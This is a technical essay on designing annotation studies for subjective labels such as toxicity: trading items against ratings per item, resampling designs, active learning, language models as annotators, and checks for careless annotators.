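Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study labels used for testing rather than training. A requester has a fixed number of labels to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Each label is right with a probability q above 0.5. The requester can collect one label for every test item, or use fewer items and take a majority vote of several labels for each. The requester then picks the classifier that agrees with more of the resulting labels.

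Suppose the classifiers are right on 80% and 85% of comments, each label is right 70% of the time, all errors are independent, and the budget is 1,500 labels. The requester's chances are then approximately as follows.

| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the majority label | Chance of picking the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 70% | 92% |
| 3 | 500 | 78% | 87% |
| 5 | 300 | 84% | 85% |

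Cleaner labels make the test worse because they cost too many items. If the better classifier's true lead is ε, its expected lead on the test is

$$(2q - 1)\,\varepsilon$$

With single labels, a true lead of 5 percentage points shrinks to 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. A majority of three labels raises q to 0.784 and the expected lead to 2.84 points, 1.42 times as large. But the test then has a third as many items, so its random error is √3, or 1.73, times as large. The error grows more than the lead for any value of q, because using three labels can never increase the lead by more than a factor of 1.5.

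This calculation only compares averages, so it doesn't prove that single labels give the best chance of choosing correctly. Dorner and Hardt prove this for sufficiently large budgets, using a theorem about how quickly the probability of a rare error falls as a sample grows. For smaller samples, they calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and single labels were best in every case.

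Single labels are good for ranking classifiers but not for measuring their accuracy. In the example, the two classifiers would score about 62% and 64%, far below their true accuracies of 80% and 85%, because wrong labels make more right answers look wrong than wrong answers look right. Dorner and Hardt list measuring accuracy as one of three exceptions to their advice. Another is when unlabelled items are expensive, as in the chatbot example.

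The remaining exception matters most for toxicity. The proof assumes that labels are at least as reliable on comments that only the better classifier gets right as on comments that only the worse one gets right. Contested comments can violate this assumption. Suppose only the better classifier is right about ten contested comments, on which a random annotator gives the majority's answer 55% of the time. Only the worse classifier is right about five clear comments, on which an annotator gives the majority's answer 95% of the time. With single labels, the better classifier gains an average of one point on the contested comments (5.5 wins minus 4.5 losses) and loses 4.5 on the clear ones. The worse classifier comes out ahead, and testing more comments of the same kinds would make this wrong result more certain. Majority labels would need about 50 ratings per comment to put the better classifier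 ahead.

In this model, the "right" answer is whatever the majority of the whole crowd would say. If 30% of people find a comment toxic, the model treats their ratings as errors, so the theorem doesn't help a requester who wants to know about that minority. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge this limit. They recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to learn where annotators disagree and why, and moving to single labels once the instructions and annotator pool are settled.

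### The case for many ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, start from the view that a subjective item has a distribution of answers instead of one right answer. No dataset has enough items and ratings to test every combination of N and K, so they simulate the ratings:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, such as the Stanford toxicity data, so that a computer can generate artificial items with any number of ratings.
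2. Generate K ratings per item for a human crowd, and K answers per item for model A from the same distributions.
3. Generate K answers per item for model B from slightly distorted distributions, which makes A the better model by construction.
4. Score both models against the crowd, repeat thousands of times, and check whether A's lead is statistically significant. This means that the p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the models were equally good, is below 0.05.

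One score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer to an item and the crowd's. Spending the budget on more ratings per item rather than more items helped on this score, in some cases up to 100 ratings per item or more. With 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 ratings per item. When the researchers only counted how many items each model came closer on, adding items helped more than adding ratings. Slight shifts in the distances don't change this count, so making them steadier with extra ratings adds little.

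Distances need many ratings per item. Suppose 30% of people find a comment toxic, and model A labels it toxic 30% of the time and model B 40% of the time. With unlimited ratings and model answers, A's distance from the crowd would be 0 and B's would be 0.10. With only five of each, chance raises the average distances to 0.22 for A and 0.25 for B. With 100 of each, the averages are 0.05 and 0.10, so the gap between the models has grown from about 0.02 to 0.05. The random error in the test's overall result stays roughly the same, because each distance is steadier but there are fewer items to average. When models are scored by accuracy instead, collecting more ratings per item increases the random error faster than the gap between the models.

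In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to answers that fall into categories. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. The table shows the smallest budget at which each score detected the better model, and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the crowd's shares for each possible answer.

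| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings needed | Best K | Total variation: ratings needed | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that reliable tests often need more than ten raters per item but can manage with about 1,000 ratings in total. That total needs caution, because at 120 ratings per comment it covers only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because model B's answers are distorted in the same general way on every item. A real model might recognise open insults but miss coded slurs, and a test with eight comments could easily contain no slurs.

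The best number of ratings per item (K) also depends on how researchers judge a test. For total variation on the three safety datasets, 80 to 140 ratings per item gave the lowest p-values, but 5 to 7 gave the narrowest confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values for A's lead). In another simulation, based on the toxicity data and using 2,500 ratings, A came closer to the crowd than B in 86% of tests with one rating per item, 77% with ten, and 87% with 250.

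### How much the two sides disagree

The theorem and the simulations agree about accuracy on questions with two answers. On the toxicity data and D3CODE, *Forest vs Tree* found that accuracy was best with one or two ratings per item. The clearest exception in the table is the question with 12 possible answers. Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only questions with two answers, and they say that repeated labels might be competitive when a plurality vote decides among several.

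Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion about ranking translation systems. They collected professional translators' ratings of translated passages, nearly 140,000 in all, and simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets. They measured how often a second study preserved every significant difference found in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend one rating per item over two ratings on half as many documents. They warn that the best choice depends on whether raters or items vary more. Trained translators with detailed guidelines may well differ less from one another than people giving their own reactions to toxic comments.

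The real disagreement concerns tests of how well a model matches the spread of opinion, and even there the need for many ratings depends partly on the score. The simulated models answer each item K times, as a chatbot might if someone asked it repeatedly. Many classifiers instead output a probability directly. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a probability r of being toxic, and a single human rating y is 1 for "toxic" and 0 otherwise. If a share p of people say "toxic", the expected squared error is

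$$E[(r - y)^2] = (r - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The last term is the same for every classifier, so it cancels out when the requester compares two of them, leaving only their squared distances from the true share. With enough comments, the requester can therefore tell from one rating per comment which classifier fits the label distributions better. The requester still can't tell how the labels for any particular comment are distributed, or which comments divide people. Learning either of those requires a high K, whatever the score.

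### Ratings for training on label distributions

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested how the number of annotators per item affects training. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs, and 100 people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on soft labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 annotators per pair, then measured how well it matched the human label distribution on new pairs and how well its uncertainty tracked human disagreement. The table shows how much of the total improvement over majority labels each number of annotators achieved.

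| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution | Identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three annotators give a fair idea of the most popular answer, which has the most influence on the measure of fit. They give a much poorer idea of how divided people are, because three people can only agree completely, split two to one, or all differ. The pattern was similar in a larger dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, related to DICES-350. Using three annotators achieved 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution but only 62% of the improvement in identifying divisive conversations. Using ten achieved 96% and 83%, respectively.

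These results don't show how to divide a budget between items and ratings per item, because Kohli kept the number of items fixed. Twenty annotators per item cost twice as much as ten in this experiment, and the extra money might have been better spent on new items.

Research on emotions in dialogue also suggests diminishing returns. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, tried to predict one annotator's label from other annotators' labels for the same utterance. In three datasets, revealing a second label improved the prediction about a third to two-fifths as much as revealing the first.

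### When the same person rates many items

The formulas for a single comment hold as long as its K ratings come from K different people chosen at random. Combining comments causes problems because the same annotator usually rates many of them. An annotator who considers all swearing toxic will raise the toxic share of every comment they rate that contains a swear word.

If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the average of that person's m ratings has

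$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

times the variance it would have if the ratings were independent. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Five hundred ratings from 25 people then give about as much information about the dataset average as 172 independent ratings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard correction for test questions that come in related groups, which works like a sliding scale. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, every score counts.

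A researcher who treats judgements from the same annotator or about the same document as independent is more likely to find differences that don't exist. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports a simulation of equally good summarisation systems, with three judgements per summary and between 3 and 300 annotators. Tests that treated all judgements as independent found a difference more often than the intended 5% of the time. The error rate was correct only when each annotator judged a single document and the researchers averaged the judgements for each document.

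Adding more items can't make up for having too few annotators. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a benchmark for emotional text generation in which the same three annotators rated everything. Differences between the annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between the language models accounted for only 0.7%. One model ranked third with all three annotators, first when one was left out, and last when a different one was left out. The researchers calculated that 27 annotators rating the existing 290 sentences would make the ranking acceptably reliable, but that three annotators wouldn't be enough even with 500,000 sentences.

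### Three ways to resample the ratings

Homan and colleagues and *Forest vs Tree* both treated ratings of different items as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by resampling real ratings. Resampling means drawing items and annotators at random from an existing dataset, with repeats allowed, to imitate running the study again. The researchers drew them in three ways:

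- *One set of annotators for everything.* Draw the items, then draw K annotators and use those same people's ratings for every item. This requires a fully crossed dataset like DICES-350.
- *New annotators for each item.* Draw the items, then draw K annotators separately for each one from the people who rated it. This breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items, as the earlier studies did.
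- *Whole batches.* Draw batches, then draw items and K annotators within each batch, and use the same annotators for all of that batch's items. This imitates the batches of 20 comments in the Stanford data.

Model A's answers came from the same source as the human ratings, and the researchers randomly changed a fraction of model B's answers. With 30% of B's answers changed, these are the smallest budgets at which the models differed significantly on the Stanford data.

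| Score | New annotators for each comment | Best K | Whole batches | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |
| F1 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |

When each person's ratings were kept together, finding a significant difference in accuracy between the models took about five times as many ratings, 2,500 instead of 500. When the researchers changed only 20% of B's answers, making the models harder to tell apart, it took 5,000 instead of 1,000. The factor of five is approximate because the researchers tried only certain numbers of ratings. In the first comparison, 1,000 ratings were too few when each person's ratings were kept together and 250 were too few when they weren't, so the true factor could be anywhere between 2 and 10.

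On DICES-350, with 20% of the answers changed, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference using accuracy when each conversation had new annotators. When the same annotators rated every conversation, 50,000 were not enough. Using mean absolute error required 1,000 ratings with new annotators for each conversation and 2,500 with the same annotators throughout.

The recommended values of K are less reliable than the general result. Each Stanford comment has ratings from only five people, so a simulated design with K = 20 reuses the same five answers. The researchers acknowledge that drawing so heavily on small pools is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. The best K for essentially the same score on the same dataset was 120 in *Forest vs Tree* and 9 or 20 in this study. Requesters shouldn't copy any of these numbers, but they can apply the methods to ratings from their own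 task.

### Choosing N and K from a pilot

The number of ratings to collect per item (K) depends on the result the data must support, so it helps to write that result down first. For ranking two yes-or-no classifiers by their agreement with the majority, the starting point is one rating per item and as many items as possible. For soft-label training, it is about 10 ratings per item, or 20 if the model has to recognise divisive items. For reporting the share of raters who consider a single comment toxic, or one group's view of that comment, K comes from the standard-error formula. If the data must support several results, K should be the largest number any of them requires, at least for the items that result concerns.

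A small crossed pilot is worth running, with 20 annotators from the intended pool all rating the same 50 comments. This costs $125 at 12.5 cents per rating. The comments should come from the same source as the main dataset, because a pilot full of contested comments would exaggerate the disagreement. If each annotator rates ten of the comments again a few days later, the changed answers give an estimate of how much disagreement comes from inconsistency.

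**Separating the sources of variation.** *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a suitable model. Each rating is the sum of an overall average, the item's toxicity, the annotator's severity and noise, as in the earlier comparison of nested designs. The noise includes slips and personal reactions to particular comments. Standard statistical software estimates the variance of each part. Suppose the pilot gives variances of 0.06 for items, 0.02 for annotators and 0.13 for noise. These match the earlier budget table, except that the variance within comments is now split between annotators and noise.

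**Project the error of each affordable design.** Psychologists call this a decision study, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends the same procedure for automated ratings. Divide each variance by the number of items, annotators or ratings that the design averages over. With J annotators who share the work equally, the dataset average has a standard error of

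$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{N} + \frac{0.02}{J} + \frac{0.13}{NK}}$$

| Design | Annotators (J) | Comments per annotator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 5 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.064 |
| 2,000 × 5 | 200 | 50 | 0.012 |
| 500 × 20 | 200 | 50 | 0.015 |
| 100 × 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.029 |

Hiring 200 people instead of 5 to rate the same 2,000 comments cuts the error by four-fifths without adding any ratings, but 195 more people have to spend time reading the instructions. An estimate of annotator variance from 20 people can easily be wrong by a third, so it helps to repeat the projection with a higher variance before committing the budget.

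A team that plans to compare models can rehearse the analysis by resampling the pilot many times using the planned assignment, running the planned test on each sample, and counting how often it picks the right model. The simulated difference between models should be one that would matter in practice. If each annotator will rate a batch of 20 comments, the resampling must keep those 20 ratings together. A pilot of fifty comments can't represent a large dataset, so the result is a rough guide. Korn and Welty's team has published its simulator, and Dorner and Hardt offer an online calculator for comparing two classifiers. If annotators will judge the models' own answers, Riley and colleagues recommend giving all the answers to a prompt to the same person, so that a harsh annotator affects every model equally.

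DICES excluded 19 of its 123 annotators (15%). At that rate, a requester who needs 25 usable ratings from a group should buy 30. If no single number of ratings per item suits every purpose, the number can vary between items. With a budget of 10,000 ratings, a requester could collect one rating for each of 6,000 comments and 100 for each of 40 others, then use the large set to rank classifiers and the small one to see how opinion divides on particular comments. The requester should draw the 40 at random from each type of comment that matters, because choosing only comments that look controversial would make the whole dataset seem more divided than it is.

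## Getting by with fewer human ratings

Twenty ratings for each of 2,000 comments cost $5,000 at 12.5 cents a rating. A requester who can't afford that can buy only the most informative ratings, get more information from each annotator, or use a language model for some of the rating. All of these methods estimate ratings that nobody has collected, so they work best for people whose opinions are easy to predict.

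### Letting a model choose the comments

In *active learning*, a partly trained classifier determines which items people should rate next. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Buy ratings for a small random set of comments and train a classifier on them.
2. Run the classifier on all the unrated comments and find those it is least certain about.
3. Buy ratings for those comments and add them to the training data.
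4. Retrain the classifier and repeat until the money runs out or the classifier stops improving.

Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy. If the classifier gives a comment a probability p of being toxic, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 when the classifier's predicted probability p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0.08 when p is 0.99. Buying ratings for high-entropy comments saves money if the classifier is uncertain because it has seen too few examples like them. But p can also be close to 0.5 because the classifier has correctly learned that people split evenly. In that case, more ratings won't reduce the entropy, and the procedure will keep buying ratings for the same kind of comment.

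*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces this problem to the common assumption that every item has one true label. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues observed the problem in practice in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024). On tweets about moral values, choosing uncertain items initially made a model worse at predicting individual annotators. The procedure kept collecting ratings for tweets it already had, on which the annotators simply disagreed.

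Active learning may not help much even when the goal is to predict the majority's answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared four active learning methods with random selection for training classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. With 500 labels collected over ten rounds, none of the four was reliably better than random selection. A language model had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, which left less room for active learning to improve the selection. It could be more useful in an unfiltered pool where attacks are rare.

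Active learning also selects an unrepresentative set of comments, so the requester can't use them to estimate how common toxicity is on the whole platform.

### Choosing the annotator as well

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) uses a version of BERT with a separate output layer, or *head*, for each annotator. The heads share what the model learns about language, but each one predicts a single person's ratings. This makes it possible to separate uncertainty about how each annotator would answer from disagreement between annotators. Suppose three heads give a comment a 95% probability of being toxic and three give it 5%. Each prediction is fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, but their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Selecting comments on which the group is divided would therefore include this one, but selecting comments on which individual annotators are hard to predict would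 not.

Wang and Plank tested both approaches on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, each rated by the same six people, and on a hate speech dataset of posts from the social network Gab, which Prabhakaran and colleagues also used. Group-level uncertainty worked well on both datasets, but individual uncertainty worked well only on the Gab posts. Performance levelled off after the model had used about 30% of the ratings. At that point, one version had an F1 score of 52.3, measured against the majority vote, which was 94% of its score with all the ratings (55.8).

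Much of this saving seems to come from the later ratings adding little, however the requester chooses them. On the Gab posts, buying ratings at random predicted the majority about as well as the selection method did. On the Brexit tweets, random buying was slightly better than group-level entropy at identifying tweets that divided people. With the group-level methods, every available annotator rated each chosen comment, so these methods selected comments rather than people.

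Van der Meer and colleagues' method selected one annotator to give one rating for each chosen item. They compared random selection with three rules: picking the person who has most often given the rarest label so far, the person whose earlier items least resemble the new one, or the person whose record differs most from everyone else's. They tested these rules on seven tasks from three datasets. The table shows the reduction in ratings for one task from each dataset, compared with using every rating.

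| Task | Ratings per item | Saving, one annotator at a time | Saving, all available annotators at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 73 | 30–38% | 0.1% |
| Care for others in tweets | 4 | 0.4–6% | 0.2–13% |
| Dehumanising comments | 3 | 3–63% | 25–60% |

Choosing annotators one at a time had a clear advantage only for the chatbot conversations, where the method had dozens of people to choose from. Even there, picking annotators at random saved 37%, almost as much as the best rule, so most of the benefit came from not buying all 73 ratings.

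Choosing the most unusual annotator did affect whose opinions the model learned. Van der Meer and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual ratings, where 0 is a perfect match. The rule reduced this distance from 0.45 to 0.37 for the tenth of annotators whom the model predicted worst, but the distance from the overall label distribution rose from 0.10 to 0.14. The rule also made conversations look more divisive than they were. Late in the process, ratings from random annotators showed about the right amount of disagreement for 64% of conversations, compared with 17% under the rule. A requester who wants to report label distributions would have to correct for how the annotators were chosen.

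In both experiments, the researchers simulated data collection by revealing existing ratings. In a live project, the annotator the method selects may have left. The requester also needs annotator identifiers from the start, and enough ratings from each person to learn how they rate.

Dissenters are likely to be the hardest to model. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of model that predict individual annotators' ratings, using a large collection of datasets. The models generally did better for people who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better for people who had supplied more ratings. Collecting more ratings from each dissenter may therefore not close the gap.

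### Asking each person for more

An annotator who is 51% sure a blurred photograph shows a frog and one who is certain will both answer "frog". Asking for a probability records the difference. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people labelled 1,000 small photographs, most of which had divided earlier annotators. Participants gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label with its own probability, and ticked any labels they thought were definitely wrong.

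Image classifiers trained on probabilities from about six people per image performed about as well as those trained on single answers from 51 people per image. On new images, the average loss (lower is better) was 1.37 with the probabilities and 1.33 with the single answers, a difference within the margin of error. The approach needed about 8.5 times fewer annotators, but each answer took considerably longer, so it wasn't 8.5 times cheaper.

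The saving depends on why people disagree. Let q be one annotator's own probability that a comment is toxic, and let p be the average of q across the pool. Suppose that annotators who have to choose will answer "toxic" with probability q. The average of K such answers has a variance of p(1 - p)/K, as in the standard-error formula. If the same K people state their probabilities instead, the variance is

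$$\frac{p(1-p) - \overline{q(1-q)}}{K}$$

where the bar means an average over the pool. If everyone is individually unsure and gives a probability of 0.3, the variance is zero and one person is enough. If 30% of people are certain that the comment is toxic and 70% are certain that it isn't, q(1 - q) is zero for everyone and asking for probabilities saves nothing. Blurred photographs are closer to the first case and disputed insults to the second. No answer format can recover an opinion that nobody in a small sample holds.

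Another option is to ask annotators how other people would answer. *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared eight question formats with 1,960 crowd workers, who judged how positive or negative the emotion on a face was. Workers gave one label, all plausible labels, a ranking or probabilities, and answered either for themselves or as they expected others to answer.

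The most efficient format asked workers to tick every label they thought others would choose. It matched the accuracy of the ordinary question with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less total working time, so each worker must have spent about 31% longer. Asking workers for probabilities took longer and did not give the most accurate results, because they put too much weight on too few labels.

Chung and colleagues recommend their results mainly for tasks where people disagree because the material is ambiguous. Workers can imagine reading an ambiguous face differently, but they may know little about how another group reads a comment. If only 5% of the pool recognises a slur, the other 95% will probably predict that nobody objects. Asking them how members of the targeted group would react could produce a stereotype of that group, and the averaged guesses would look like real ratings from its members.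 A requester who uses predictions should also collect people's own answers, store the two separately, and check the predictions about each group against ratings from its members.

### Language models as annotators

Labels from a language model can be much cheaper than human ratings. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, a human rating cost 8.3 cents and a rating from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents. The researchers trained classifiers on 3,800 human labels costing $316, and on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels costing $28. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels did better with three of the four language models used as a base. With one of these, the F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for human labels. The ranking was the same when the researchers allowed for disagreement in the test labels.

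The wording of the question affected the model's ratings as well as people's. GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the filtered comments as hostile to immigrants when given a single question about hostility. When the researchers asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the figure fell to 22%, the same as the human rate in the test data. They had introduced the two questions because human annotators barely agreed when given only one.

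The human ratings used as the standard in this experiment came from six people, all living in Germany and mostly white, and most test comments had three ratings. The results show that a model can cheaply approximate this group's answers, but they don't show that it can represent people the group left out. Some of the model's errors were systematic, so buying more labels from it would repeat them. For example, it labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. The classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong, giving a probability above 90% to 11–30% of their wrong answers, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderator who reviews only low-confidence decisions would therefore miss more of these mistakes.

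Using many different models might seem to solve the problem by imitating a crowd. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on 1,000 comments from Civil Comments that had a median of 67 human ratings each. Each of 32 models labelled every comment once, and the researchers compared the share of models that said "toxic" with the share of people. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. Since K people have an expected squared error of p(1 - p)/K, the equivalent number of people is

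$$\text{equivalent people} = \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average squared error of the panel}}$$

The panel of 32 models gave about as much information as 1.5 human raters. If p(1 - p) averages 0.15, as in the earlier budget example, the panel's estimate for a comment would typically be off by 32 percentage points, compared with 12 for an estimate from ten people.

On three tasks about drawing inferences from short texts, similar panels were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people. Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panels to 64 models would add at most about 0.1 of a person. Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model, but on the toxicity data more than half of the variation in the models' errors was shared across the panel. Each model gave only one answer per comment, so a panel that reported probabilities might do better.

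The most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so a small panel can be better if it includes some less accurate models that are less similar. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models in panels of five or seven with models of this kind. This improved both the panel's accuracy and its match to the human distribution in all eight comparisons.

### Correcting a model with human ratings

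Requesters can also prompt a model to answer as a member of a particular group, which researchers call *persona prompting*. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) compares this with a method that uses human ratings to correct the model's ratings. The goal was to estimate how offensive different age groups find Reddit comments on average.

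Their method starts with a model's rating for every combination of comment and annotator, then collects a few human ratings at random. A second model learns from these which demographic groups the first one predicts badly, and the requester buys more ratings from those groups. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

$$\text{average model rating} + \text{weighted average of (human rating} - \text{model rating)}$$

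If the model's average is 2.0 and people in the group rate the same comments 0.5 lower, the corrected estimate is 1.5. The weights correct for uneven sampling. A rating that was twice as likely to be selected counts half as much, so asking some members of a group more often doesn't distort the group's average.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 and 200 of the 1,000 human ratings, and treated the average of all 1,000 as correct. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

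| Method | Average of three age groups | Aged 18–34 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with a few examples | 14.2 | 8.0 | 24.5 |
| Model alone, with a persona | 19.7 | 13.1 | 28.4 |
| Corrected, random sampling | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, more ratings from badly predicted groups | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

The model was least accurate for people aged 50 and over, and persona prompting made it worse. Human ratings corrected most of the error, but choosing whom to ask (targeted sampling) added little. Targeted sampling reduced the error for the oldest group by 0.4 points and tripled it for the youngest. On a second task, rating politeness, it reduced the oldest group's error more, from 13.6 to 11.2, but the average error rose, as it had on the first task. Mehrotra and colleagues present targeted sampling as a way to help particular groups, not to improve every estimate. They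 didn't compare these methods with an estimate from the 200 human ratings alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the model's ratings contributed.

Like quotas for targeted groups, this method exposes people who are often marginalised to more abuse. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend paying them accordingly.

### Showing annotators a model's suggestions

A requester might instead keep all the human annotators and show them a model's answers to speed up their work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. They identified themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in conversations about health and local communities. Five people labelled each passage, either unaided or with suggestions from a language model.

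GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. In the main experiment, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Part of the difference may be because annotators who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about whether they were helpful.

Showing annotators GPT-4's suggested labels changed their answers. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned were also chosen by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, 81–87% were. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, with the largest increase when the interface highlighted the model's choices in advance. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change.

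The suggestions increased agreement, which a requester could mistake for an improvement in the data. They also made the model look better, as GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The number of passages labelled with one theme, basing a decision on data, rose from 4 to 19, enough to change a conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

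The experiment didn't involve toxicity, and the model is no longer current. But a toxic comment also has several plausible readings, and annotators may accept the one they see first. If the purpose is to record disagreement, annotators should answer before they see any suggestion, and the test data should come from people who never saw one.

### The objection from small research groups

If good practice requires many ratings per item, only well-funded groups can follow it. Maurer and colleagues, who support perspectivism, acknowledge this problem but argue that researchers can learn a great deal from existing datasets, then spend their own money on ratings of the kinds of items that divide people, such as comments with slurs against women.

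This helps only if the earlier findings apply to the new data. The two datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed in full shared only one effect, which concerned words with negative sentiment. Computing power and software can also limit re-analysis, and these limits left them able to use only about 16% of the Stanford toxicity data.

A group without suitable earlier data can find disputed comments by rating in two stages. Suppose it buys three ratings for each of 2,000 comments, then 17 more for each comment on which the three raters disagree. If they disagree on 600 comments, the total is 16,200 ratings, which cost $2,025 instead of the $5,000 it would cost to get 20 ratings for every comment.

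The three initial ratings will miss many disputed comments, though. If 30% of the pool finds a comment toxic, there is a 37% chance that all three annotators agree. If 10% finds it toxic, the chance is 73%, so comments that offend a small minority are the most likely to get no further ratings. The group can estimate how many disputed comments it has missed by drawing 100 of the 1,400 undisputed comments at random and buying 17 more ratings for each, for about $213 extra.

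## Removing bad annotators without removing dissenting ones

Some of the ratings a requester pays for come from people who didn't read the comments. In the Wikipedia data, Balayn and Bozzon found three kinds of worker whose labels differed from the majority vote: spammers, people who made occasional mistakes, and people who understood the comments differently. The difficulty is removing the spammers without also removing the third group.

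The safest filters check things that don't depend on other annotators' ratings, such as whether an annotator follows instructions, gets questions with known answers right, reads at a plausible speed or rates the same item consistently. Filters that measure agreement are riskier because dissenters and spammers can both disagree with everyone else.

### Attention checks, test questions, timing and repeats

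An *attention check* is a request that anyone who reads it can follow. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) used three in a survey. The survey asked for people's age at the start and date of birth at the end, told them to choose "completely agree" on one item, and included questions worded in opposite directions. There was only one failure among the 39 students who took part under supervision, so people who are paying attention seldom fail such checks, but passing shows only that someone read the check.

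A *test question* is an ordinary item with a known answer. The Wikipedia project required workers to get at least seven of ten right. Someone who flips a coin on yes-or-no questions has a 17% chance of passing a test this short. A worker who always answers "not toxic" scores 90% if only one of the ten comments is toxic, but scores 50% and fails if five are. Clear cases, such as an obscene threat or a note about a missing comma, are the safest choices, because a sincere dissenter could fail a borderline question.

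Response times are easy to record. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word comment takes 15 seconds to read, so someone who rates many such comments in two seconds each isn't reading them. A three-word insult can be read and rated in two seconds, so the cut-off should depend on the length of the comments and on the annotator's usual pace. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) dropped responses to their survey of researchers that were finished in under two minutes, when the median was almost 14. A timing rule doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it misses spammers who leave the page open before they click.

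A requester can check annotators against their own earlier answers by showing some comments a second time, preferably days later, and counting how often the answer stays the same. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic data, careful annotators repeated their answers 93.4% of the time. If a requester repeats ten comments and requires at least eight matching answers, about 2% of annotators with that rate of consistency would fail by chance, and about 5% of annotators who answered by flipping a coin would pass. Annotators will change their minds more often about difficult comments, so a batch of disputed ones needs a lower pass mark.

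An annotator who always clicks "not toxic" gets a perfect score on the repeat test, and one who clicks "toxic" on a random tenth of comments would pass it about three times in four. Test questions with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments catch both kinds of annotator, which is a good reason to use the two checks together. At 12.5 cents a rating, ten test questions and ten repeats cost $2.50 per annotator, or $500 for 200 annotators.

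### Agreement with other annotators

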